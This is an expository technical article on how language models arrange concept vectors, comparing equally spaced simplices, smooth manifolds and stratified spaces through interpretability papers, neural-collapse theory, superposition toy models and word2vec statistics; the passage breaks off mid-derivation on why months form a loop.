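# The geometry of concepts in language models: equally spaced simplices versus manifolds and layered sheets

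## The vectors in question and the shapes proposed for them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. It first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then transforms these vectors layer after layer until it can score every candidate for the next token. Each vector marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the positions of these points tend to reflect how the words' meanings are related. In the best-known example, from the word vectors of the early 2010s, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

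Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, disagree about how the points for related concepts are arranged. One view is that a network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so training pushes the concepts as far apart as possible, and every month of the year ends up equally far from every other. On the rival view, distance reflects meaning, so January lies near February and far from July, and the months form a loop. Some researchers propose a patchwork of pieces with different numbers of dimensions instead of a single smooth shape. The disagreement is partly a real dispute about language models and partly a result of people measuring different vectors.

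### Five kinds of vector

A token embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token at its input. It ignores context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in a financial report. An unembedding is the vector for a token at the output, which the model compares with its final state to score that token as the next one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, writes the table of embeddings as W_E and the table of unembeddings as W_U. The two are easy to confuse because each holds one vector per token and all the vectors have the same length. GPT-2 uses a single table for both, but many later models learn two.

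Activations are the vectors between input and output, one for each layer and each position in the text. They depend on context, and they behave differently at different layers. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) pushed the activation for a weekday around a loop in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. The output changed in steps when they pushed at layer 2, but smoothly with the same kind of push at layer 28.

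Text embeddings are vectors that represent whole passages, and companies sell them as a service for search and recommendation. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied embeddings from an OpenAI model that represents each passage as a vector of 3,072 numbers, scaled to length one.

The remaining kind of vector is a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network separate from the language model. Researchers train an SAE to rebuild the model's activations from a few directions out of a large learned list. Several well-known pictures of "the geometry of a model" show these directions or the activations rebuilt from them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that separate training runs may yield different lists that describe the same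 activations equally well.

A claim about one of these objects need not hold for another. Even if the embedding of "bank" lies at a point where several meanings meet and the space is not smooth, its activations may lie on smooth curves after ten layers of context. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a formal reason for caution when comparing vectors from different places in a network. At some places, one can rescale or mix the internal coordinates and compensate elsewhere without changing any output. The changes that preserve the outputs differ from place to place, so two vectors of equal length, read at different places, may not be comparable without an explicit map between them.

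### Inner products, cosines and principal components

Three invented vectors of two numbers each serve as an example: January = (1, 0), February = (0.87, 0.50) and July = (−1, 0). The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is 0.87 for January and February and −1 for January and July. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The three vectors here have length one (up to rounding), so their cosines equal their inner products. The Gram matrix, the table of all inner products in a set of vectors, determines their arrangement up to rotation.

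All vectors of a given length form a hypersphere, which in two dimensions is a circle. On a hypersphere of radius one, the cosine c of the angle between two vectors and the straight-line distance d between them determine each other, since d = √(2 − 2c). If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, the straight-line distance is 0.52 between January and February and 2 between January and July. The distance along the surface equals the angle in radians, which is 0.52 for the first pair and 3.14 for the second. The two distances are almost the same for near neighbours but differ for remote points, so anyone reporting a "distance" between months has to specify which one they mean.

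Now spread the same three words evenly, 120 degrees apart. Every cosine becomes −0.5 and every straight-line distance 1.73.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average of a set of vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most, called the first component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. When January and February are close together, the first component accounts for about 95 percent of the variation and the second for about 5 percent. When the three words are evenly spaced, each component accounts for half, so no direction stands out. Researchers usually plot the first two or three components and look at the shape.

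Cosines and PCA plots can both mislead. If we append a third entry of 3 to each of the original vectors, as if all months had a large part in common, the distances and the PCA plot stay exactly the same, but the cosine between January and July rises from −1 to 0.8. Yao and colleagues also note that subtracting the average first can change what a cosine comparison shows. PCA plots can mislead because they show only some of the components. Modell and colleagues replotted the months and weekdays of the model Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that loops that look like tidy circles from above also weave up and down. Anthropic warns in its notes that the components left out of a clean-looking plot may be essential to the distances, even if they look like noise.

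### From fixed directions to points on a shape

The idea behind much of this research is the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is in French", and a layer holds its features as a "weighted sum of associated vectors", in the wording of *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). As a formula,

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

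where x is the activation, v_i is the fixed direction for feature i, and a_i is the strength of that feature in the present text. Most strengths are zero at any moment. The number of features n can exceed the number of dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

The name covers several claims. Yao and colleagues distinguish the sum above from the older observation that pairs of related words differ by a constant offset, and from the claim that a linear formula can read a property off an activation. In the *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah notes that "linear" can mean either that each feature occupies a single dimension or that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers addition and scaling the deeper property, and thinks most interpretability work could adapt if some features turned out to have several dimensions. *Not All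 Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) disputes only the claim that each feature occupies a single dimension.

A single direction can encode only a binary concept, according to slides by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, so it cannot represent all twelve months. Twelve directions, one per month, would be enough, but the formula does not determine where they point relative to one another. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment. One researcher gives another the complete list of a model's features and the inputs on which each is active. The second researcher then builds a copy of the activation space, placing the directions almost at random, nearly at right angles. The copy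 has every feature, but the arrangement of the directions no longer reflects the order of the months. Mendel thinks the model probably uses that order, but this is a separate claim that needs its own experiments.

The generalised formula gives that order a place. Following Modell and colleagues, with the notation trimmed,

$$x = a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2 + \dots + a_n p_n, \qquad p_i \in M_i$$

where M_i is now a set of unit vectors, and the text determines which member p_i of the set enters the sum. For months M_i could be a circle, p(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · w, with u and w two perpendicular unit vectors and θ advancing 30 degrees per month. The strength a_i then records how much the passage concerns a month at all, and θ records which one. Shrink the circle to the single point v_i and p_i equals v_i for every text. Do this for every feature and the sum turns back into the linear formula, which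 is therefore a special case.

Bhalla and colleagues write the same idea without a separate strength, so each term is a point on a shape. The linear hypothesis is then the case in which every shape is a ray, made up of all positive multiples of v_i. Strictly, the ray must have finite length, because they require bounded shapes. They offer the formula as a model to reason with and do not claim that it describes real networks.

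Any curve can also be described as a very large set of fixed directions, one for each of its points, so we need a criterion for when a feature with several dimensions is a single feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together. Their example of parts that are never active together is "breed of dog", with one direction per breed. By this definition, the corners of a simplex are reducible but a continuous circle is not. Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is.

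### Simplex, manifold, stratified space

A regular simplex is a set of points that are all the same distance from one another, such as the four corners of a regular tetrahedron. A regular simplex with n points needs n − 1 dimensions, so one for the twelve months needs eleven. Park and colleagues propose that simple categories form simplices, though not necessarily with equal sides, and that hierarchies form larger flat-sided shapes (polytopes) built from those simplices.

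The word "simplex" can be confusing because it also appears in "probability simplex", the set of all ways to divide a probability of 1 among some options. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) places a model's outputs in a probability simplex, which is possible however the model's internal activations are arranged.

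Equal spacing also depends on how each axis is scaled. Any twelve points that span eleven dimensions, however unevenly spaced, can be turned into a regular simplex by stretching the coordinates suitably. Whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes a set of vectors vary equally in every direction, does this when applied to twelve such points. It cannot do this to twelve points on a flat circle, because they span only two dimensions, but it can if the circle also has slight ripples in nine further directions. A finding of equal distances therefore means little unless we know how the researchers chose their coordinates.

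A manifold is a shape that, close up, looks like flat space of one fixed dimension. The standard example is the surface of the Earth, which is curved as a whole but flat enough locally for a street map. A rubber band is close to a one-dimensional manifold, but a figure of eight isn't a manifold because four arms meet at its crossing. Interpretability papers use the word loosely. Bhalla and colleagues call it "partly convention" and "partly hope", and use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie.

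Modell and colleagues derive the shape from the concept. They define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assume a continuous one-to-one match between values and points. A cycle of values then gives a loop, a range of years gives a curve with two ends, and twelve separate values give twelve separate points. Those twelve points are also a manifold, of dimension zero, even if they are the corners of a simplex. Simplices and manifolds are therefore not strict alternatives, and the more important questions are how the points are spaced and whether the distances between them represent anything.

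A stratified space consists of pieces of different dimensions joined together. A balloon on a string is an example, since the skin has two dimensions, the string has one, and the knot matches neither. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, concluded that the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B form a stratified space. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, introduced a statistical test for tokens where the space is not smooth. Robinson's poster for that paper marks some candidates in a plot of Mistral 7B's embeddings, at places where the cloud of points narrows to a pinch or a cusp.

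In this debate, "sheet" usually means one low-dimensional piece, most often a surface, but the term has no fixed technical meaning. "Layered sheets" is an informal name for a stratified space.

### Predictions for twelve months

The table applies each proposed shape to the months, with vectors of length one centred on the origin. The numbers are calculated for ideal cases, and values from measured vectors would scatter around them.

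| | Regular simplex | Smooth loop | Stratified space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distances | All equal, about 1.48 | On a flat circle: 0.52 for neighbours, 1.41 for months three apart, 2 for opposite months | No single prediction; May, also a verb, might sit at a joint with another piece |
| Spread over principal components | Eleven components with 9% each | Two components with 50% each; more components if the loop bends | Number of local directions changes from piece to piece |
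| Between January and February | No month or date; at most a blend of the two | Dates around the turn of the month | Intermediate values within a piece, nothing in the gaps between pieces |
| Moving from January to July | July gains as January fades, and no other month pulls ahead of the rest | Along the loop, February to June take their turns; straight across, the path leaves the loop and crosses its centre | Gradual within a piece, possibly abrupt at a joint |

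The upper rows separate the pictures less well than they seem to. A smooth closed curve can pass through all twelve corners of a simplex in calendar order. The months would then be equally far apart in a straight line and spread evenly across eleven components, yet every point on the curve could still stand for a date. Only distance along the curve would show how far apart two months are in the calendar. Wurgaft and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared distances between months inside the model with distances between the corresponding outputs, measured along a curve through those outputs. The correlation was 0.89 when they measured the internal distances along a fitted loop and 0.53 when they measured them in a straight line.

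The opposite mixture is also possible, with points in calendar order around a circle and nothing meaningful between them. Olah suggested in 2024 that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous shape. Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test and concluded that weekdays behave like seven discrete states on a circle. They concede that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they come in seven distinct values, and that colours might behave differently. Pairwise distances alone could not have shown whether the shape is continuous, because seven states on a circle and seven samples from a continuous ring have the same distances.

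The shape matters to anyone who wants to read or change a model's internal state. If concepts are well-separated directions, a list of directions is a nearly complete inventory, and adding a multiple of one of them to an activation (steering) is a sensible way to alter behaviour. If concepts lie on curves, the list contains fragments whose common meaning is hard to see, and steering in a straight line can leave the region the model normally uses. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example from a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering between two positions produced garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. Goodfire is an interpretability company whose researchers also worked on the papers by Wurgaft and Bhalla, so a fair share of the recent case for curved steering comes from one source. If Gupta and colleagues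 are right about weekdays, steering along the curve could fail too, because ordinary text would produce no states along most of the curve between two days.

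## Theory and toy models that predict equal spacing

Training pushes vectors apart in at least three settings: classifiers trained until they make no errors, contrastive training, and small networks that must store more features than they have dimensions. In each case, the formula for the loss, the number that training minimizes, shows why well-separated vectors lower it. The original results come from image classifiers, encoders and toy networks, and language modeling meets their conditions only in part. However, in a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost equally spaced anyway.

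### The regular simplex and the chance baseline

Take n vectors of length one and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$0 \le \lVert v_1 + \dots + v_n \rVert^2 = n + n(n-1)c, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad c \ge -\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The cosine reaches this minimum when the vectors sum to zero, which makes them the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin. The minimum is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and −0.09 for twelve. The distance between corners is √(2n/(n − 1)), which gives the 1.48 for twelve months in the table above. As n grows, the cosine approaches 0 and the distance approaches 1.41, so the vectors in a large set are nearly at right angles when they are as far apart as possible.

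The number of dimensions limits how many points can be equally far apart. If n points all lie a distance s from one another and we subtract their average, their Gram matrix becomes

$$G = \frac{s^2}{2}\left(I - \frac{1}{n}J\right),$$

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. G has rank n − 1, which means that the points span n − 1 dimensions. A space of d dimensions therefore has room for at most d + 1 equidistant points.

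The tips of any n mutually perpendicular vectors of length r also form a regular simplex, because every pair is r√2 apart, but its centre is not at the origin. Subtracting the average vector moves the centre there. Any two different vectors then have an inner product of −r²/n, and each has a squared length of r²(1 − 1/n), so the cosine between them is −1/(n − 1). Vectors that are only roughly perpendicular give a slightly uneven simplex.

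Random vectors in high dimensions are roughly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 2,048 that is about 0.022, so 99.7 percent of pairs have cosines within 0.066 of zero and lie between 1.37 and 1.46 apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound for random vectors whose entries are all ±1/√d, which says that the probability of a cosine exceeding μ in size is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). For twelve such vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the chance that any of the 66 pairs has a cosine beyond 0.1 is under half a percent. Twelve random vectors would therefore form a nearly regular simplex without any training. We would see nearly equal distances between months if the model represented the months as unrelated, so such distances are not evidence of a force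 that spreads the months out.

The average cosine is even less informative. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that if n vectors have equal lengths after their average is subtracted, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), whatever their arrangement. The twelve months have a mean cosine of −0.09 whether they lie on a flat circle or form a simplex. For this reason, Abrahao withdraws simplex claims made in an earlier version of the paper and suspects that other published claims have the same flaw. The shapes differ in the standard deviation of their cosines, which is 0.67 for the circle, zero for the simplex and about 0.02 for random vectors.

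### Neural collapse in classifiers

The best-documented case of training that pushes representations towards a simplex comes from image recognition. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The final-layer activations for images of the same class converged towards the class mean. After the overall mean was subtracted, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, with pairwise cosines tending to −1/(C − 1) for C classes. The vectors used to score the classes, which correspond to unembeddings in a language model, came to point in the same directions as the class means. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse.

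The loss in these experiments is cross-entropy, which is also the loss for next-token prediction. For an input of class c with final activation h, and scoring vectors w₁ to w_C, it equals

$$\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-(w_c - w_k)\cdot h}\Bigr).$$

Each exponent contains a margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores a wrong one. Once every answer is right, longer vectors always widen the margins, but weight decay penalises large weights and so limits length. For a fixed limit, the average margin is largest when the scoring vectors sum to zero and the activations of each class point along that class's own vector. The loss is then lowest when the margins are equal, because the loss is exponential and narrowing one margin raises it more than widening another by the same amount lowers it. Margins are equal for every pair of classes only when the vectors have equal lengths and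 are separated by equal angles, so the best arrangement is a regular simplex.

Suppose a classifier has to name the month, and each input has exactly one right answer. Suppose also that each month's class mean and scoring vector point in the same direction, and that the product of their lengths is 10. In a simplex, the correct month's score exceeds every other month's by 10.9, and the loss is about 0.0002. On a flat circle, it exceeds the neighbouring months' scores by only 1.3, and the loss is 0.43. The loss rewards only the correct name, so it penalises the circle for placing neighbouring months such as January and February close together.

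### Contrastive training and uniformity

Contrastive training works without named classes. An encoder receives two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and has to give them similar vectors while giving other items different ones. For an item x, its partner y and a set of unrelated items z, all mapped by the encoder f to vectors of length one, the usual loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau} + \sum_z e^{f(x)\cdot f(z)/\tau}},$$

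where τ is a constant. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that with very many unrelated items the loss splits into two parts. One rewards alignment, meaning that partners lie close together. The other rewards uniformity, meaning that the vectors as a whole cover the hypersphere evenly. They measured uniformity with the logarithm of the average of exp(−2D²), where D is the distance between two randomly chosen items. Encoders trained directly on the two measures did as well as or better than encoders trained on the contrastive loss.

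For a small set of items, the best arrangement under this measure is again a simplex, for much the same reason as in a classifier. The average squared distance between n unit vectors cannot exceed 2n/(n − 1). Because exp(−2D²) is decreasing and convex in D², its mean is lowest when every squared distance equals that maximum. This is possible only for up to d + 1 items. Beyond that, the ideal is an even covering of the whole sphere, in which some items are closer together than others. The alignment term and the encoder's tendencies, rather than the uniformity term, determine which items become neighbours, so a loop of months can lie within an evenly covered sphere.

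Contrastive training is also the usual method for text-embedding models, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. The uniformity result therefore applies most directly to vectors like the text embeddings that Modell and colleagues studied, and provides little evidence about the activations of a model such as Llama.

### Superposition in a toy network

Elhage and colleagues (2022), a group mostly from Anthropic, built the toy network behind much of the talk about spreading features out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the input is a list x of n feature strengths, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

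$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, I_i is the importance of feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Column i of W is the direction the network uses to represent feature i.

When only feature i is active, the restored value of every other feature j should be zero. Before the ReLU, that value is x_i times the inner product of the two directions, plus the offset. A positive inner product leaves an error unless a negative offset cancels it, while the ReLU turns a negative result into zero. So two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions (an antipodal pair). Three fit in a plane at 120 degrees, and four fit in three dimensions as a tetrahedron. In these arrangements, the network makes errors only when two features are active together.

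Packing features tightly is worthwhile when they are rare. An antipodal pair uses half a dimension per feature, a triangle two thirds and a tetrahedron three quarters, but the overlap between two active features is −1 in the pair, −0.5 in the triangle and −0.33 in the tetrahedron. When features were common, the network represented only the most important ones, each in its own perpendicular direction. As features became rarer, it arranged them in pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, and at greater rarity in other shapes such as pentagons.

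The network arranged its features in many small shapes at right angles to one another. The result therefore does not predict one large simplex, although it is often cited for the view that models place features as far apart as possible. Three antipodal pairs in three dimensions form an octahedron, in which each feature is 2 away from its opposite and 1.41 away from the other four. A simplex in the same space would hold only four features. The features in this version are independent, so it makes no difference which of them share a pair or a triangle. Months are not independent, and correlated features lead to other arrangements even in the same toy network.

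### The conditions that language breaks

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse: no more classes than dimensions plus one, equally many examples of each class, one correct label for each input, and training far past zero error. If each possible next token counts as a class, language modelling violates all of them. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. In TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, each token appears 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. More than half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same input can have more than one correct next token. Most language models see their training text a few times at most.

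A model has too few dimensions for all its tokens to form one simplex, but the twelve months could still form one in any current model. Unequal frequencies are a more serious problem for the prediction, because they change which arrangement is best. Wu and Papyan review studies of image classifiers, which found that the vectors of rare classes can merge when the imbalance is strong enough. Abrahao derives a related effect for groups of tokens. Weight decay acts on each token's unembedding, so the penalty on a group's average vector grows with the number of different tokens in the group. Larger groups should therefore have shorter average vectors, which distorts the simplex. Abrahao found this ordering in the unembeddings in all 24 comparisons of model, dataset size and grouping.

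Wu and Papyan tested how far models move towards collapse despite these obstacles. They trained transformers of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories. For each of 29,233 tokens, they averaged the final activations over contexts where that token came next. In larger models the average cosine between these means fell to a plateau of about 0.001, while the variation of the cosines relative to their average increased. They take this to suggest that overlap becomes concentrated in certain pairs, but this relative variation can also rise just because the average has shrunk. They saw clearer progress towards an even covering of the hypersphere, measured by the variation in the logarithms of the distances between the means.

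Part of that progress may simply reflect the models' width, because even random vectors look more uniformly spaced in wider models. Wu and Papyan varied the width of their models from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and over that range the standard deviation of random cosines falls from 0.125 to 0.031. A separate experiment avoids this problem by comparing 21 copies of one model, all 768 dimensions wide and differing only in the order of the training data. Evenness of spacing accounted for 49 percent of the variation in their loss on unseen text. In these small models, more even spacing went with better prediction, but the correlation doesn't show whether the spacing caused the improvement.

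Their finding that activations for the same next token draw together in larger models also calls for caution. They divided the variance of the activations by the fourth power of the distance between class means, rather than the usual second power. The class means also grew longer with width and training, and longer vectors alone would lower this measure. Abrahao attributes a spurious scaling trend in the earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* to the same measure. Using measures that do not depend on vector length, Abrahao found no consistent trend with size in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

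### When a context has several next tokens

When several tokens could follow a text, training favors a finite gap between their scores. If January has a probability of 0.6 and February 0.4, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and a wider gap makes predictions worse. Training favors ever wider margins only over tokens that never follow the text.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out which geometry this produces. They treat the final activation for each context as a free vector that training can place anywhere, ignoring what a real network can compute from the text. With the unembeddings as the rows of W and the context vectors as the columns of H, they minimise

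$$\mathrm{CE}(WH) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. Letting the penalty λ shrink towards zero stands in for very long training. The model can give a token zero probability only with an infinitely low relative score, so the scores keep growing. One part of the score table stays finite and records how often each permitted token occurs. The growing part depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. It approaches the cheapest table in which all permitted tokens tie and every other token scores at least one point less, with cost measured by the lengths of the vectors needed to produce the table.

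A regular simplex appears when the data are perfectly symmetric. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and there are six contexts, one for each possible pair of next tokens. Every two tokens share exactly one context, and the four unembeddings form a regular tetrahedron. Each context vector, which is the model's final activation for that context, points along the sum of the unembeddings of its two next tokens. Two context vectors are at right angles if their contexts have one next token in common and point in opposite directions if they have none. The six context vectors therefore form an octahedron and, unlike the unembeddings, are not equally spaced.

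Real language lacks this symmetry. For general data, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues propose an approximation in which two tokens' unembeddings are more similar the more contexts both tokens can follow, after a correction for the average. The theory predicts a simplex when all pairs of words are equally interchangeable. Contexts that any month can follow affect all twelve months equally. A context such as "the snow in" is followed by some months more often than others, and if July never follows it, it makes the unembeddings of the winter months more similar to each other. The predicted patterns closely resembled those in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128 dimensions. The theory requires about as many dimensions as tokens, which this small model has but ordinary language models do not.

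*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) breaks the same table of permitted tokens into its main directions of variation. In a small dataset about organisms, the first direction separates plants from animals and the second separates mammals from other animals. The paper shows that, under a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, training learns the directions with the largest variation first. Broad categories would then shape the arrangement before fine distinctions do.

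A passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice with different continuations, so a long context almost always has one correct answer in the training data, as a classifier's input does. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this case with invented languages in which every context has one correct next token. In the simplest language, each input combines a serial number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes, and the answer is one of eight labels such as "red circle". The labels themselves don't indicate that "red circle" is closer to "red square" than to "blue star". After 30 passes through the data, the activations still grouped inputs by shared colour and shape, but after 10,000 passes they had moved close to the equal spacing of neural collapse, most clearly in the largest models.

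Meaningful distances thus appeared even though the labels were unambiguous, and long training mostly removed them. The removal was less complete in the more language-like versions. Some uneven structure remained at the end of training when category frequencies were unequal, and narrow models kept much of the grouping by category when the grammar was tree-like. Language models usually see each passage about once, so they may never reach the late stage at which the toy models lost their structure. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave that question open.

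Published checkpoints of real models show a different pattern. Abrahao sorted tokens into ten categories and measured how much of the variance in activations lay between categories as Pythia models trained. This share peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7 percent by mid-training. In four of six model sizes, it then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A steady drift towards equal spacing would not produce this later rise, although the variance share does not measure the angles between categories.

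At the end of training, activations that precede the same next token still differ a great deal. In 13 of Abrahao's 14 models, these differences make up 79 to 91 percent of the total variance; under full collapse they would be zero. Abrahao also proves that some spread within a category is unavoidable. For a category of two tokens,

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I,$$

where D is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, q̄ is the average probability of the first token within the category, and I is the amount of information the context gives about which of the two comes next. R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between their unembeddings. The probability can change only if the activation moves, and a limited R means that it has to move by a certain amount. The proof covers two tokens, and the general version is a conjecture. The floor is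 also low: in a direct test on pairs of tokens, the typical variance along the relevant direction was 21 times the required minimum. It rules out a category shrinking to a single point, but the average activations for its tokens could still be equally spaced.

### How many features fit, and where they may point

Garg and colleagues give bounds for features in general rather than next tokens. They assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, called representation vectors, and ask when each feature's strength can be recovered from the inner product of the activation with a probe vector. Recovery can fail even if activations have this form, because the inner product also includes interference from the other active features.

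Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and each strength must be read to within ε. For a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. The construction gives the features random, nearly perpendicular directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the interference from k active features cannot exceed ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear scheme needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, which is close to the number that the construction uses. Arbitrary non-linear methods need only about k log(m/k), by older results on recovering sparse signals.

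By the formula in their proof, with ten active features and ε = 0.5, about 23,000 dimensions are enough for a million features and about 45,000 for a trillion. With twenty active features, the formula gives about 91,000 dimensions for a million features. The number of dimensions grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the number stored. These dimensions are enough even in the worst case, when all the interference adds up. With random directions in 2,048 dimensions and ten features active at full strength, the typical error is only about 0.07, because much of the interference cancels.

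Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the bounds do not imply that the representation vectors must be perpendicular to one another, even in a model with many features. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one shared vector to all the representation vectors and a different shared vector to all the probes. When the shared vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature can still be read. Adding the same vector to every point leaves all distances unchanged, so the example removes the right angles but keeps the equal spacing.

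If no representation or probe vector is longer than one, different features must become perpendicular as the permitted error shrinks to zero. But at a permitted error of 0.1, the bound on the cosine is 0.55, which is loose enough for January to lie closer to February than to July.

The bounds may be stricter than necessary for representing months, because they cover every combination of k active features, including January and July together, while most mentions of a month concern one at a time. If a probe only has to detect whether the month is January, a circle in two dimensions is enough. A probe along January gives 1 for January and at most 0.87 for any other month, so a cut-off of 0.93 separates them. The gap is 0.13, compared with 1.09 in a simplex, so much less noise would cause errors.

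## Theory and toy models that predict circles, curves and clusters

Equal spacing suits independent or interchangeable concepts, but words in real text are neither. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and "ski" appears near some months more often than others. Models that learn from these patterns place related words close together. For the simplest models, researchers can calculate the resulting shape just from how often words appear near each other.

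### From word counts to coordinates

Word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example, learns a vector for each word. Its training increases the inner product of words that often occur near each other and decreases it for unrelated words. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that a common version of this training implicitly factorises a table of word statistics. Factorising a table means finding vectors whose inner products reproduce its entries. Up to a constant, the entry for words i and j is their pointwise mutual information,

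$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The entry is 0 for unrelated words and 0.69 for words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly. The table in their solution is

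$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is almost the same as the PMI for moderately related words but always stays between −2 and 2.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by the table and changes only by an overall factor, the eigenvalue. One eigenvector might have positive numbers for winter words and negative numbers for summer words, and a large eigenvalue would mean that this contrast explains much of the co-occurrence in the text. If φ_μ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue λ_μ, coordinate μ of word i is

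$$w_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i).$$

An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. Karkada, Simon and colleagues also found that the model learns these patterns one at a time during training, much as Zhao and Thrampoulidis found for next-token prediction with a squared-error loss.

To find the shape of a small group of words, such as the months, we need only their part of the table. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the table, the principal components of the twelve month vectors are the eigenvectors of the twelve-by-twelve block, once we subtract the average.

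### Why months form a loop

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out these eigenvectors under one assumption, that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry in the co-occurrence table as November and December. They call this translation symmetry because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

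Write C(s) for the entry of two months that are s months apart, and multiply the table by a wave that completes k cycles per year. For month t the result is

$$\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k(t+s)}{12} = \Bigl[\sum_s C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k s}{12}\Bigr]\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{12}.$$

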